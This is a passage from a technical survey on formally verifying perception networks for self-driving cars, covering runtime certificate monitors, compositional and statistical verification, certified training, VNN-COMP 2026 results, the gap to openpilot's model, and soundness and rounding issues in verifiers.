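The method proves a bound on the average steering change for blended simulator images at fixed positions. It assumes that the network steers well in clear conditions, that the car stays close enough to the route for its camera to capture those images, and that a small average steering change keeps the car in its lane.

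### Checking each output at run time

Checking a proposed pair of lane lines takes much simpler software than finding them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) uses this difference to avoid verifying the network. The main software sends a small monitor each planned action, along with a certificate containing sensor data as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor blocks the action if the evidence fails its checks.

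A lane certificate contains the camera image, the two lane lines as curves seen from above, a matrix that converts this view to the camera's view, and brightness thresholds. The monitor makes two checks:

- **Geometry:** The lines must be nearly parallel and the right distance apart, such as 12 feet (3.7 metres) on a US freeway.
- **Conformance:** The monitor filters the image for edges and bright areas, then compares it with a mask in the shape of each line. The best match must be strong enough and lie on the proposed line.

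Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot itself corrected within a few seconds. The checks failed when cars waiting at a traffic light hid the lines, and when the right-hand line was too faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, more than five times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

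A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. The geometric check rejected one such image from a real near-crash, but a band in a more plausible position might pass both checks. Jackson and colleagues therefore added lidar points to the certificate, so the monitor can check that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with a model car, this version rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. The monitor still relies on the main software's estimate of where the ground is.

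They have not formally verified the lane monitor, which has 325 lines of code including library calls, but they did prove by hand that a 32-line monitor for a different certificate is correct. The smaller monitor checks whether lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance cover the lane ahead densely enough to rule out any obstacle above a certain width and height.

A similar proof for the lane monitor would show only that accepted lines are parallel and match bright marks or edges in the image, not that those marks are the right lane boundaries. Jackson and colleagues consider the lane certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one because following lane markings is a social convention.

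*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) uses a small neural network as the checker. The paper's evidence is experimental, so the checker would have to be verified before it could support a proof.

### Splitting a network to save memory

Duong, Shriver and colleagues point out that networks have grown faster than the memory of the GPUs that verifiers use. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents their tool CoVeNN, which breaks a verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones to address this.

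In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier chooses a set A of possible values at the cut. It then proves that the part before the cut maps every input in X into A, and that the part after the cut maps every value in A into Y. If the verifier is sound, the two proofs together give a deterministic proof for the whole network. In the Audi study, however, A came from recorded images and needed a monitor.

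The difficulty is choosing A. If A gives only a separate range for each value at the cut, the proof loses the relationships between those values, as interval arithmetic did with h1 − h2. CoVeNN repeatedly refines its assumptions to keep the smaller problems accurate enough. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as other state-of-the-art verifiers.

Splitting reduces the memory a proof needs but does not help specify the inputs. Extending the Audi proof to the early layers would still require an exact description of every image in which the road bends right.

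### Splitting perception from control

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also split the verification of a whole vehicle into parts. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes it for systems that combine neural networks with other components. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics from the perception network and sensor. If the car is safe whenever perception meets an assumption A, and perception always meets A, the whole system is safe.

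Different tools can verify the two halves. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a neural network verifier for the network and a proof assistant for the rest, and connects them with a specification language called Vehicle.

For example, suppose a controller corrects 20% of the measured distance from the lane centre at each step. A true offset e with a measurement error v then becomes e − 0.2(e + v). If the error never exceeds 0.25 metres, a car that starts within 0.25 metres of the centre stays there, because 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. This is the control half of the proof. The perception half is to prove that the error stays within 0.25 metres, which Serrano and colleagues did in only 218 of their 400 cells and only for generated images.

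Geng and colleagues estimate bounds on the perception error from recordings of complete system runs instead of proving them. They use conformal prediction to compute bounds that should hold throughout a new run with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They then compute every state the vehicle can reach if the errors stay within those bounds. If all these states are safe, a new run is safe with at least the same probability.

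Bounding only the largest error in a run takes far fewer recorded runs than bounding the error at each step separately, as with the class scores of a segmentation network. But a single bound applies the worst error everywhere, and the error often depends on the state. A camera image can blur at high speed, for example. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions, each with its own bound. In the lane example, if the error reaches 0.4 metres in bends but only 0.1 metres on straights, a single bound guarantees only that the car stays within 0.4 metres of the centre. With separate bounds, that limit shrinks towards 0.1 metres on a long straight.

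The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, with camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, it computed significantly smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method whose bounds vary over time.

The reachability step is a proof if the vehicle model is correct. The limit on the perception error is only statistical, and it assumes that new runs have the same distribution of starting states and errors as the recorded ones, so it does not cover an attacker or a new type of road. The limit also applies to whole runs. With one-minute runs and a probability of 95%, an average of up to three runs per hour could leave the computed set.

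## Can detection and segmentation networks be trained to be verifiable?

Training can make small image classifiers much easier to verify, but it also makes them less accurate. The results for detection and segmentation networks are less complete, and several of them show that a network resists attacks without proving that it is robust.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training images. Certified training tries to lower the loss for the worst image in the perturbation set around each training image. Finding that image exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so the training program computes an upper bound on that image's loss instead.

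Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the method for classifiers. Let mᵢ be a proven lower limit, over the whole perturbation set, on the correct class's lead over class i. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the verified loss is

L_ver = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The true worst-case loss is never higher than this. Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, used interval bounds to compute such limits during training.

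A small example shows how this loss changes the weights. Suppose x lies in [0, 1], and one network computes the correct class's lead as ReLU(x) + 0.5 while another computes it as 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5. The two leads are always equal, so both networks have the same ordinary loss. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. With only one wrong class, the verified losses are 0.47 and 0.97. Training therefore moves the second network's weights from 2 and −1 towards 1 and 0, which gives the same output with tighter bounds.

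In practice, training works better with plain intervals than with tighter methods such as CROWN. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) attributes this to a better-behaved loss. A slight change in a weight can abruptly change CROWN's lower bounding line, which probably makes its loss harder to minimise.

The verified loss can be far too pessimistic, so MTL-IBP, one of the strongest current methods, mixes it with an adversarial loss:

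L = α × L_ver + (1 − α) × L_adv.

L_adv is the loss on the most harmful image that a quick attack finds. The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv and L_ver, so for any one image some α between 0 and 1 makes the mixed loss equal to it. If L_adv is 0.4, L_ver is 3 and α is 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.66. A larger α favours proofs over accuracy. SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the attacked image, so its loss is not a sound upper limit on the worst case. Networks trained with either method still need a separate verifier to prove anything.

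### Tight bounds and expressive power

Some useful calculations require neurons to cancel each other out, which loosens interval bounds. Suppose a network has to respond to a stripe about 1 unit wide, but not to one of width 0 or 2. It can compute

ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

which is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0 and x = 2. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the true output lies between 0.8 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives 0.4 to 1.2, a range four times as wide. Certified training penalises this looseness even though the detector of stripes is stable. It may then settle for a simpler function that separates stripes from other shapes less well.

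This helps explain why certified training lowers accuracy. Real robustness lowers it too, because a network that must give the same answer throughout a perturbation set can't use fine details that the perturbation could erase.

### Accuracy and timeouts for classifiers

Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 VNN-COMP benchmark that uses six convolutional classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64-pixel ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that the label cannot change.

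| Images and noise per value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

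Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 exceeded the 1,000-second limit without producing a result. Run one after another, those checks alone would take at least 832 hours, or about five weeks.

A shorter verification time limit has little effect on comparisons between training methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds. This reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for their MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for their SABR networks, while the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy stayed the same. They describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but in these two cases it is a factor of six to seven.

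Published accuracies in this field are also somewhat too high. Researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to keep results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method's trade-offs worsened. The competition's classifiers may have the same bias, because Kaulen proposed that benchmark and trained its networks with the same software.

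Progress has been slowest at larger perturbations. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training, the oldest method in the comparison, still gives some of the best trade-offs when well tuned. More recent methods have clearer advantages at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

### From one label to thousands of boxes or pixels

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) identifies IoU matching, non-maximum suppression and box regression as obstacles to guarantees for detectors. Rare objects, pre-trained weights and the number of outputs also complicate certified training.

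A CIFAR-10 classifier has nine leads to bound per image, one over each wrong class, while a segmentation network with 19 classes and a 2,048 × 1,024 output has 37.7 million. Plain intervals suit segmentation well because they take only about twice the computation of an ordinary forward pass, regardless of the number of outputs, whereas CROWN has to work backwards from each output. For a detector, the training loss can also match the property being verified by requiring only one candidate near each object to stay confident throughout the perturbation set.

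Matching determines which candidate detection is trained to detect each labelled object. SSD, a widely used single-pass detector, matches labelled boxes to fixed template boxes, so small changes to the image do not affect the match. DETR matches them to predicted boxes, so the best match can change as the image varies within the perturbation set. Training could keep the match from the original image. If matching minimises the same loss as training, an upper bound computed with this fixed match is still valid, because rematching can only lower the loss. The bound may be loose when two of DETR's queries could both detect the same pedestrian.

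For the box itself, Cohen and colleagues suggest using their IoU bound during training, since it takes little time to compute. The loss could be 1 minus the lowest possible IoU. For a 10 × 10 box whose edges can each be off by 5 pixels or more, that loss is 1. Widening the bounds further doesn't change the loss, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the weights. A detector with very loose bounds would have this problem at the start of training.

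The loss that Cheng designed for lane networks avoids this problem. It averages how far the lower and upper bounds of an output fall outside the tolerance. If the tolerance runs from −1 to 4 and the bounds are −2 and 5.5, the overshoots are 1 and 1.5 and the loss is 1.25. Narrowing the bounds lowers this loss however wide they are. A detector could first train on box coordinates with this kind of loss, then switch to IoU once the bounds are tight enough.

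A network whose output never changes has perfectly tight bounds, so training for tight bounds can make a network miss rare objects. Suppose that one of the 845 candidates in the reduced YOLOv2 covers a pedestrian and has a verified loss of 3, while each of the others has a loss of 0.05. The background then contributes 42 of the total loss of 45, and training could lower the total by making the network less confident everywhere. Giving objects or rare classes more weight would counteract this. Cheng duplicated training images in which the lane centre was at least 100 pixels from the middle of the image, partly to emphasise rare events.

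Most detectors also start from a backbone trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, without any training to keep bounds tight. Cohen and colleagues could not verify any box with plain intervals on their shallow networks, and a deep backbone would probably give much looser bounds. Interval training can still start from such weights, and Kaulen and colleagues found that it gave better results when they spent more time on the ordinary loss. But tightening the bounds may require changing most of what the backbone has learned.

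Cheng's bounds start at a late layer, so the earlier layers cannot loosen them. A detector trained this way could keep its backbone, but the guarantee would cover changes in the features rather than in the image.

### Results for perception networks

Cohen and colleagues left certified training for detectors as an open question in 2024. Nirala and Sarkar have since published *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025), on certified runway detection with YOLO. Lébé and colleagues cite this paper but still consider certified defences for detectors to be at an early stage.

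Lébé and colleagues' own detector, LipSSD, limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input, instead of computing intervals. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does, measured here in the ℓ2 norm, and a chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. They rebuilt the SSD detector from these layers, except for one pooling layer and the part that predicts box coordinates.

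The table compares LipSSD with an ordinary SSD on the driving dataset KITTI, the runway dataset LARD and the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC. The figures are mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5. The attack perturbs images to make the predicted boxes wrong, and the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1 for KITTI and LARD and 3 for VOC.

| Dataset | SSD, no attack | LipSSD, no attack | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
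|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 79.8 | 76.8 | 27.5 | 70.4 |
| LARD | 95.1 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 20.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 56.6 | 2.6 | 33.2 |

On KITTI, LipSSD loses three points on unaltered images but keeps most of its precision under attack. That attack would change each value by only 0.14 of a grey level if spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image. The loss on VOC is much larger, at 22 points. Lébé and colleagues suspect that harder datasets need more complex models or a 1-Lipschitz backbone trained in advance, because LipSSD's constraints rule out ordinary pre-trained weights. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but runs at the same speed.

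These are test results, and a stronger attack might do more damage, but LipSSD's structure could support a partial certificate. If a candidate's class scores change by at most L times the ℓ2 size of the image change, a class that leads the next by m stays ahead within a radius of m/(√2 × L). With m = 3 and L = 3, the radius is 0.71. This would prove that one candidate keeps its class, but not that its box stays in place, because the box coordinates have no such limit.

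Segmentation has no boxes to match or delete, so the same rule could certify each pixel from a single run of the network, without the noisy copies of each image that randomized smoothing needs. According to Lébé and colleagues, Massena and colleagues (2025) have already used Lipschitz-constrained networks to certify segmentation.

Cheng trained 20 ordinary lane networks, then trained each of the best six for ten more passes through the data with the robust loss. Their average performance stayed about the same, though without a guarantee for the whole training set.

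The clearest gain in deterministic proofs comes from lidar, where certified training let 3DCertify prove robustness for most 64-point objects but lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Each input was a single object with only one label to verify.

The equivalent of certified training for smoothing is training on noisy images. Fischer and colleagues did this for street scenes, which considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Chiang and colleagues did not train their detectors on noise. Doing so would probably raise the low certified precision they found, though the position and order of the boxes would still vary.

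### Designs that make verification easier

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that neurons that were always on or always off become undecided, without changing the network's output. For example, a neuron that passes on a value x between 0 and 1 is always on, but ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 gives the same value with two undecided neurons. The competition allows three times as long for the rewritten versions.

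Certified training tends to work in the opposite direction, because narrower ranges are less likely to include zero. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights also helps certified training, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The reduced YOLOv2 was also trained with one, but the competition report has no results for the same detector without it.

Extra width can make proofs harder. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, widening the network raised standard accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, but certified accuracy fell by 5.8 points and timeouts more than doubled. The wide network may still be at least as robust as the narrower one. If every image whose check timed out were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. At 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, width made much less difference.

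Pooling affects Lipschitz certificates. Lébé and colleagues replaced most max pooling with pooling that takes the square root of the sum of squares in each window. They kept one max-pooling layer with overlapping 3 × 3 windows, where one input can affect nine outputs. That layer can enlarge a change up to threefold, so the rule above can certify only a third of the radius it otherwise could. Non-overlapping windows would avoid this.

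The vision transformers in VNN-COMP use batch normalisation because it is easier to verify than layer normalisation, but the competition report does not measure the difference. The effect of batch normalisation on training is less clear. Kaulen and colleagues report that adding it, together with special initial weights and a penalty, shortened interval training and improved its results. In Lébé and colleagues' tests of adversarial training on VOC, however, an SSD reached a precision of 64.1 on unaltered images without batch normalisation and 46.6 with it. The version without it also resisted every attack better. The two versions may have used different optimisers, so normalisation might not account for the whole difference.

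## How far are verified networks from the ones vehicles run?

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof is, but by that measure the gap looks small. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGG-16 benchmark. The driving model in a current version of openpilot has 382 million, less than three times as many.

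### What openpilot runs

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes comma.ai's openpilot as the only open-source production system at Level 2, where the software steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2023, openpilot's model processed images with an EfficientNet-B2 convolutional network. The standard classifier version of that network has about 9 million parameters.

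A newer openpilot model, Cinque, is much larger. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) adapts it for a simulated driving challenge and gives the size of each part. A vision encoder with 352.9 million parameters turns each pair of camera frames into 32 tokens of 512 numbers each. A transformer with 16.2 million parameters combines the tokens over time and plans a path. The other output heads, including one that estimates the position of the vehicle ahead, have 12.5 million parameters.

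The model takes eight pairs of frames taken 0.2 seconds apart, or 16 images. Even if each image were as small as the 112 × 112 grey image that Boeing's U-Net takes, the input would have 200,704 values. The encoder turns the images into 256 tokens. If the transformer compares each token with all 256, every attention head computes 65,536 scores. In the synthetic attention tests of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, no proof succeeded with 32 tokens or more.

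The outputs are easier to specify than a detector's, because there are no boxes to match or delete. A property could require, for example, that the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead changes by no more than a metre. That estimate matters for safety because, in the adapted system, a simple rule selects the lowest of three speeds, one of which depends on the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed that speed from the rule, simulated scenes ending in an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433.

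### Verified and production networks side by side

The table sets openpilot's model beside networks from the verification work. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Network | Input values | Values that vary | Parameters | Operations | Property | Guarantee | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway locator | 196,608 | All | 16.9 million | Convolution | IoU of at least 0.5 | Proof | – |
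| Reduced YOLOv2 | 8,112 | Probably all | – | Convolution | One box still finds the object | Proof | Mostly 2 s |
| Boeing's U-Net | 12,544 | 1 (brightness) | 2 million | Convolution, upsampling | 16 peaks stay in place | Proof | Up to 3 h |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | One pixel to all | 138 million | Convolution, max pooling | Same class | Proof | 9 s to 18 min |
| VNN-COMP vision transformers | 3,072 | All | 70,000 | Attention | Same class | Proof | Up to 100 s |
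| HRNetV2, smoothed | 6.3 million | All | 66 million | Any | Same pixel labels | 99.9% confidence | 93 s |
| HRNetV2, conformal | 6.3 million | All, at random | 66 million | Any | Same pixel labels | 99% of random changes | 3.5 min |
| openpilot Cinque | 16 images | – | 382 million | Includes a transformer | Path, vehicle ahead | – | – |

Only the two HRNetV2 rows combine a full-size driving image with a standard network, and neither result is a deterministic proof about that network. The vision transformers are the smallest networks in the deterministic rows, with about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but they are among the hardest to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries about them undecided.

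### Why 138 million parameters can be easy

VGG-16 reads a 224 × 224 colour image. According to Ladner and colleagues, its 18 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved one of those three, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none of them. The results do not include the number of pixels that vary in each query, but the slow queries are probably those where many pixels vary. NNV and nnenum were also entered in this benchmark but settled none of the queries.

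VGG-16 shows why parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Its first layer has only 1,792 parameters but produces 3.2 million ReLUs, because it applies those parameters at every position in the image. One of its last layers has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the total, but only 4,096 ReLUs. The difficulty comes from undecided ReLUs, so the first layer can be harder to verify than the much larger later one.

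The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the perturbation. If one pixel changes, the 3 × 3 filters of the first layer carry the change to at most nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The verifier can treat the rest as constants. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers.

### Traffic signs and binary networks

The three traffic-sign classifiers in VNN-COMP have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, about 1% of VGG-16's, and no tool has proven anything about them. They are binarised networks, which restrict most or all weights to −1 and 1 so that they can run on cheap, low-power hardware. They take images of 30 × 30, 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and sort German road signs into 43 classes. The two larger networks classify more than 95% of unaltered signs correctly, and the smallest 82%.

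The benchmark takes three images per network and lets every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably in grey levels, which gives 45 queries in total. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and could not decide the other nine within the eight-minute limit. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and PyRAT found one.

Eight of the nine undecided queries fall on every fifth place in the list. This fits a list that repeats the five sizes of change in order, so these eight are probably the queries with a change of one grey level. If so, α,β-CROWN fooled the networks in all but one of the 36 queries with a change of three levels or more, usually within six seconds. A change of three grey levels is hardly visible, and the 96% accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal this weakness.

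The missing proofs at one level are harder to interpret because these networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU would output between 0 and 0.01, so a verifier that cannot determine the input's sign loses very little precision. The sign function could output either −1 or 1, and narrowing the input range doesn't help until the range excludes zero. A handful of such neurons may make the final bounds too loose to prove that the label stays the same, even if it never changes.

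### The memory for one street scene

A segmentation network might assign one of 19 classes to each pixel of a 2,048 × 1,024 street scene. To prove every label, a verifier has to bound the lead of the assigned class's score over each of the other 18, which makes 37.7 million leads across the image. CROWN bounds each lead with a linear expression that has one coefficient for each of the 6,291,456 input values. At four bytes per coefficient, the expressions would together fill about 950 terabytes. The graphics processor that most teams used in VNN-COMP 2026 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding all the expressions at once would take about 40,000 of these processors.

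A verifier doesn't have to store all the coefficients at once, because it can discard those of each expression after computing the expression's lowest value. Processing 500 leads at a time would reduce the memory for coefficients to 12.6 gigabytes, but it would not reduce the total computation. There would be about 75,500 batches, which at an assumed one second each would take 21 hours for one image.

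Sparsity reduces both in a convolutional network, because a pixel's scores depend only on the part of the image that the network's filters can reach. If that part measures 200 × 200 pixels, each expression has 120,000 coefficients instead of 6.3 million, and the total falls to 18 terabytes. Networks lose this advantage when they combine information from the whole image, as a transformer can in its first layer.

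HRNetV2 also computes its scores on a 512 × 256 grid and interpolates between them, which reduces the number of leads to bound to 2.4 million. If "road" has the highest score at all four grid points surrounding a pixel, it also has the highest score at that pixel. This condition fails along the edges of objects, where neighbouring grid points have different labels.

Verifying a smaller property, such as one limited to a single pedestrian, may help most. A pedestrian of 60 × 170 pixels covers about 640 grid points, which gives about 11,500 leads and reduces the number of batches from 75,500 to 23. The hidden layers still need bounds, though. One layer with 64 channels at half the image's width and height has 33.6 million neurons, nearly as many as the full-size output has leads.

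This assumes independent noise on every input value. If only the brightness varies, each bound in terms of the input has one coefficient and one constant, so the 37.7 million bounds fit in 300 megabytes. A verifier that works backwards through the network still has to handle the hidden layers' coefficients before it reaches the input.

### The time for one hour of driving

A camera that records 36 frames per second produces 129,600 frames in an hour. At 100 seconds per proof, one machine would need 150 days to verify them all, and keeping up with the camera would take 3,600 machines. The 100-second figure is optimistic because it is the VNN-COMP time limit for small vision transformers. At the pace of the conformal analysis of HRNetV2, processing the same frames would take 315 days.

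Neighbouring frames are so similar that not every frame needs to be verified. Verifying one frame per second would take 100 hours, and verifying a random sample of 1,000 frames would take 28. The sample would support only a statistical claim about the other frames, just as any test drive supports only a statistical claim about driving that wasn't tested.

The bigger problem is that the network keeps changing, while a proof applies to one set of weights. Gao and colleagues ran their final training in about one hour on a single graphics processor, and it changed the trained weights by 3.9%. Even this small change would void every earlier proof about the complete network. NNV can also verify a network whose weights vary within a range, but the bounds are looser because the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs.

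Their method may make some of the verification work reusable. They left openpilot's encoder unchanged and trained only the later layers and a small added network, so any bounds already proven on the encoder's tokens would still hold. Only the 29 million parameters after the encoder, plus the added network, would need new proofs. If someone can bound the encoder, this could save most of the computation, because the encoder has 92% of the original model's parameters and processes all the pixels.

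### Can a verdict of "proven" be wrong?

A proof is worth only as much as the program that produced it. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 penalised the following numbers of answers in the main track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Almost all benchmarks it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers |
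| SuperSimple | 14 | Encoded logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated images of a vehicle |
| CORA | 1 | Encoded logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors. The error totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but invalid counterexamples only raise false alarms. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors are probably false alarms. α,β-CROWN's single error is probably a false alarm too, because no tool produced a valid counterexample for that query, and the rules would have awarded points for a claimed proof that no valid counterexample contradicted.

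Under that rule, a tool can also get credit for a lucky guess. In the benchmark of generated vehicle images, other tools proved eight properties and found violations in 12, leaving one query open. SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, so it must have scored on the open query, although it had only sampled the inputs. It also appears to have reported two of the 12 violated properties as proven, because sampling missed the violations even though only five input numbers vary in these queries.

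This makes ACT's perfect score on the vision transformer benchmark look more doubtful. That benchmark has few counterexamples that could expose a false proof. ACT took about one second per query, even on those that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. On the slanted digits, where eight queries had violations, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's answers, although this doesn't show that its transformer proofs are wrong.

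SoundnessBench tests for such errors. The α,β-CROWN team built its networks with counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so a tool that reports one of the affected properties as proven must be wrong. Of 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT seven. All three proved the same 14 properties. ACT did not enter. The results are good evidence that the three tools handle convolutions and ReLUs correctly, which are the main operations in the benchmark, but they provide no evidence about attention, pooling or interpolation, which driving networks also use.

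### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic as exact, but both the verifiers and the networks compute with rounded numbers. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and vehicle chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

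The competition's organisers now treat a counterexample as conclusive only if it violates the property with no numerical tolerance when they run the network on a fixed software version. If the violation holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not invalidate another tool's proof. This seems to have happened in a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 violations, so at least one property counted as both proven and violated.

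The difference could be larger in a vehicle, because many chips run networks with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. In the common 16-bit format, a class score near 10 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so a proven lead of 0.001 may disappear. A safety engineer could require every proven lead to exceed a bound on the total rounding error, but someone would have to derive that bound for the particular chip.

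Faster verification can also weaken guarantees about floating-point rounding. PyRAT competed without a GPU in 2025, and its developers described it as sound under floating-point rounding in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It competed with a GPU in 2026, and the developers now claim floating-point soundness only for CPU calculations.

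### Proofs that another program can check

Independent proof checking would reduce the need to trust a large verifier. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

Suppose a verifier derives y ≤ 2x and x ≤ 1, and concludes that the output y cannot reach 3. Its proof can consist of two multipliers, 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second. A checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds them to get y ≤ 2, which confirms the conclusion. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and its code can be short enough for people to inspect line by line. For branch and bound, the proof needs multipliers for every case and evidence that the cases cover the whole perturbation set.

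These proofs could become very large. Boeing's U-Net has about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. Storing one four-byte multiplier for each would take 6.4 megabytes per case, or 64 gigabytes for a proof with 10,000 cases. The checker would also have to confirm that the inequalities follow from the network's weights.

### Progress since 2023

The perception benchmarks have hardly changed since 2023. In the 2026 competition, the reduced YOLOv2, the vision transformers, the traffic-sign classifiers and the small camera-motion networks all have 2023 in their names, and the VGG-16 benchmark dates from 2022. The new benchmarks in 2026 mostly test other things, such as soundness, certified training and the new version of VNN-LIB. Better results on the perception benchmarks would show that tools have improved on old problems, but not that they are closer to verifying production models.

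Participation has grown faster. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks in 2025, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. More teams are also willing to attempt perception networks. YOLOv2, the vision transformers, VGG-16 and the traffic signs seem to have been in the extended track in 2025, but in 2026 enough teams voted for them to put them in the main track. The earlier placement comes from an overview in the 2026 report that appears to be carried over from 2025, since its 16 main-track and nine extended-track benchmarks match that year's totals.

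The tools are also getting faster. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new technique cut total running time by more than half on a set of control problems. If verifiers halved their running time on a fixed driving network every year, starting from 100 seconds per frame, it would take about 12 years before one machine could keep up with a camera at 36 frames per second.

The part of openpilot that processes images grew from roughly 9 million parameters in the 2023 model to 353 million in Cinque. Size alone does not necessarily make a proof harder, as VGG-16 shows, but Cinque also passes its tokens through a transformer. The only transformers in VNN-COMP that classify images directly have two or three layers and at most 16 image patches.
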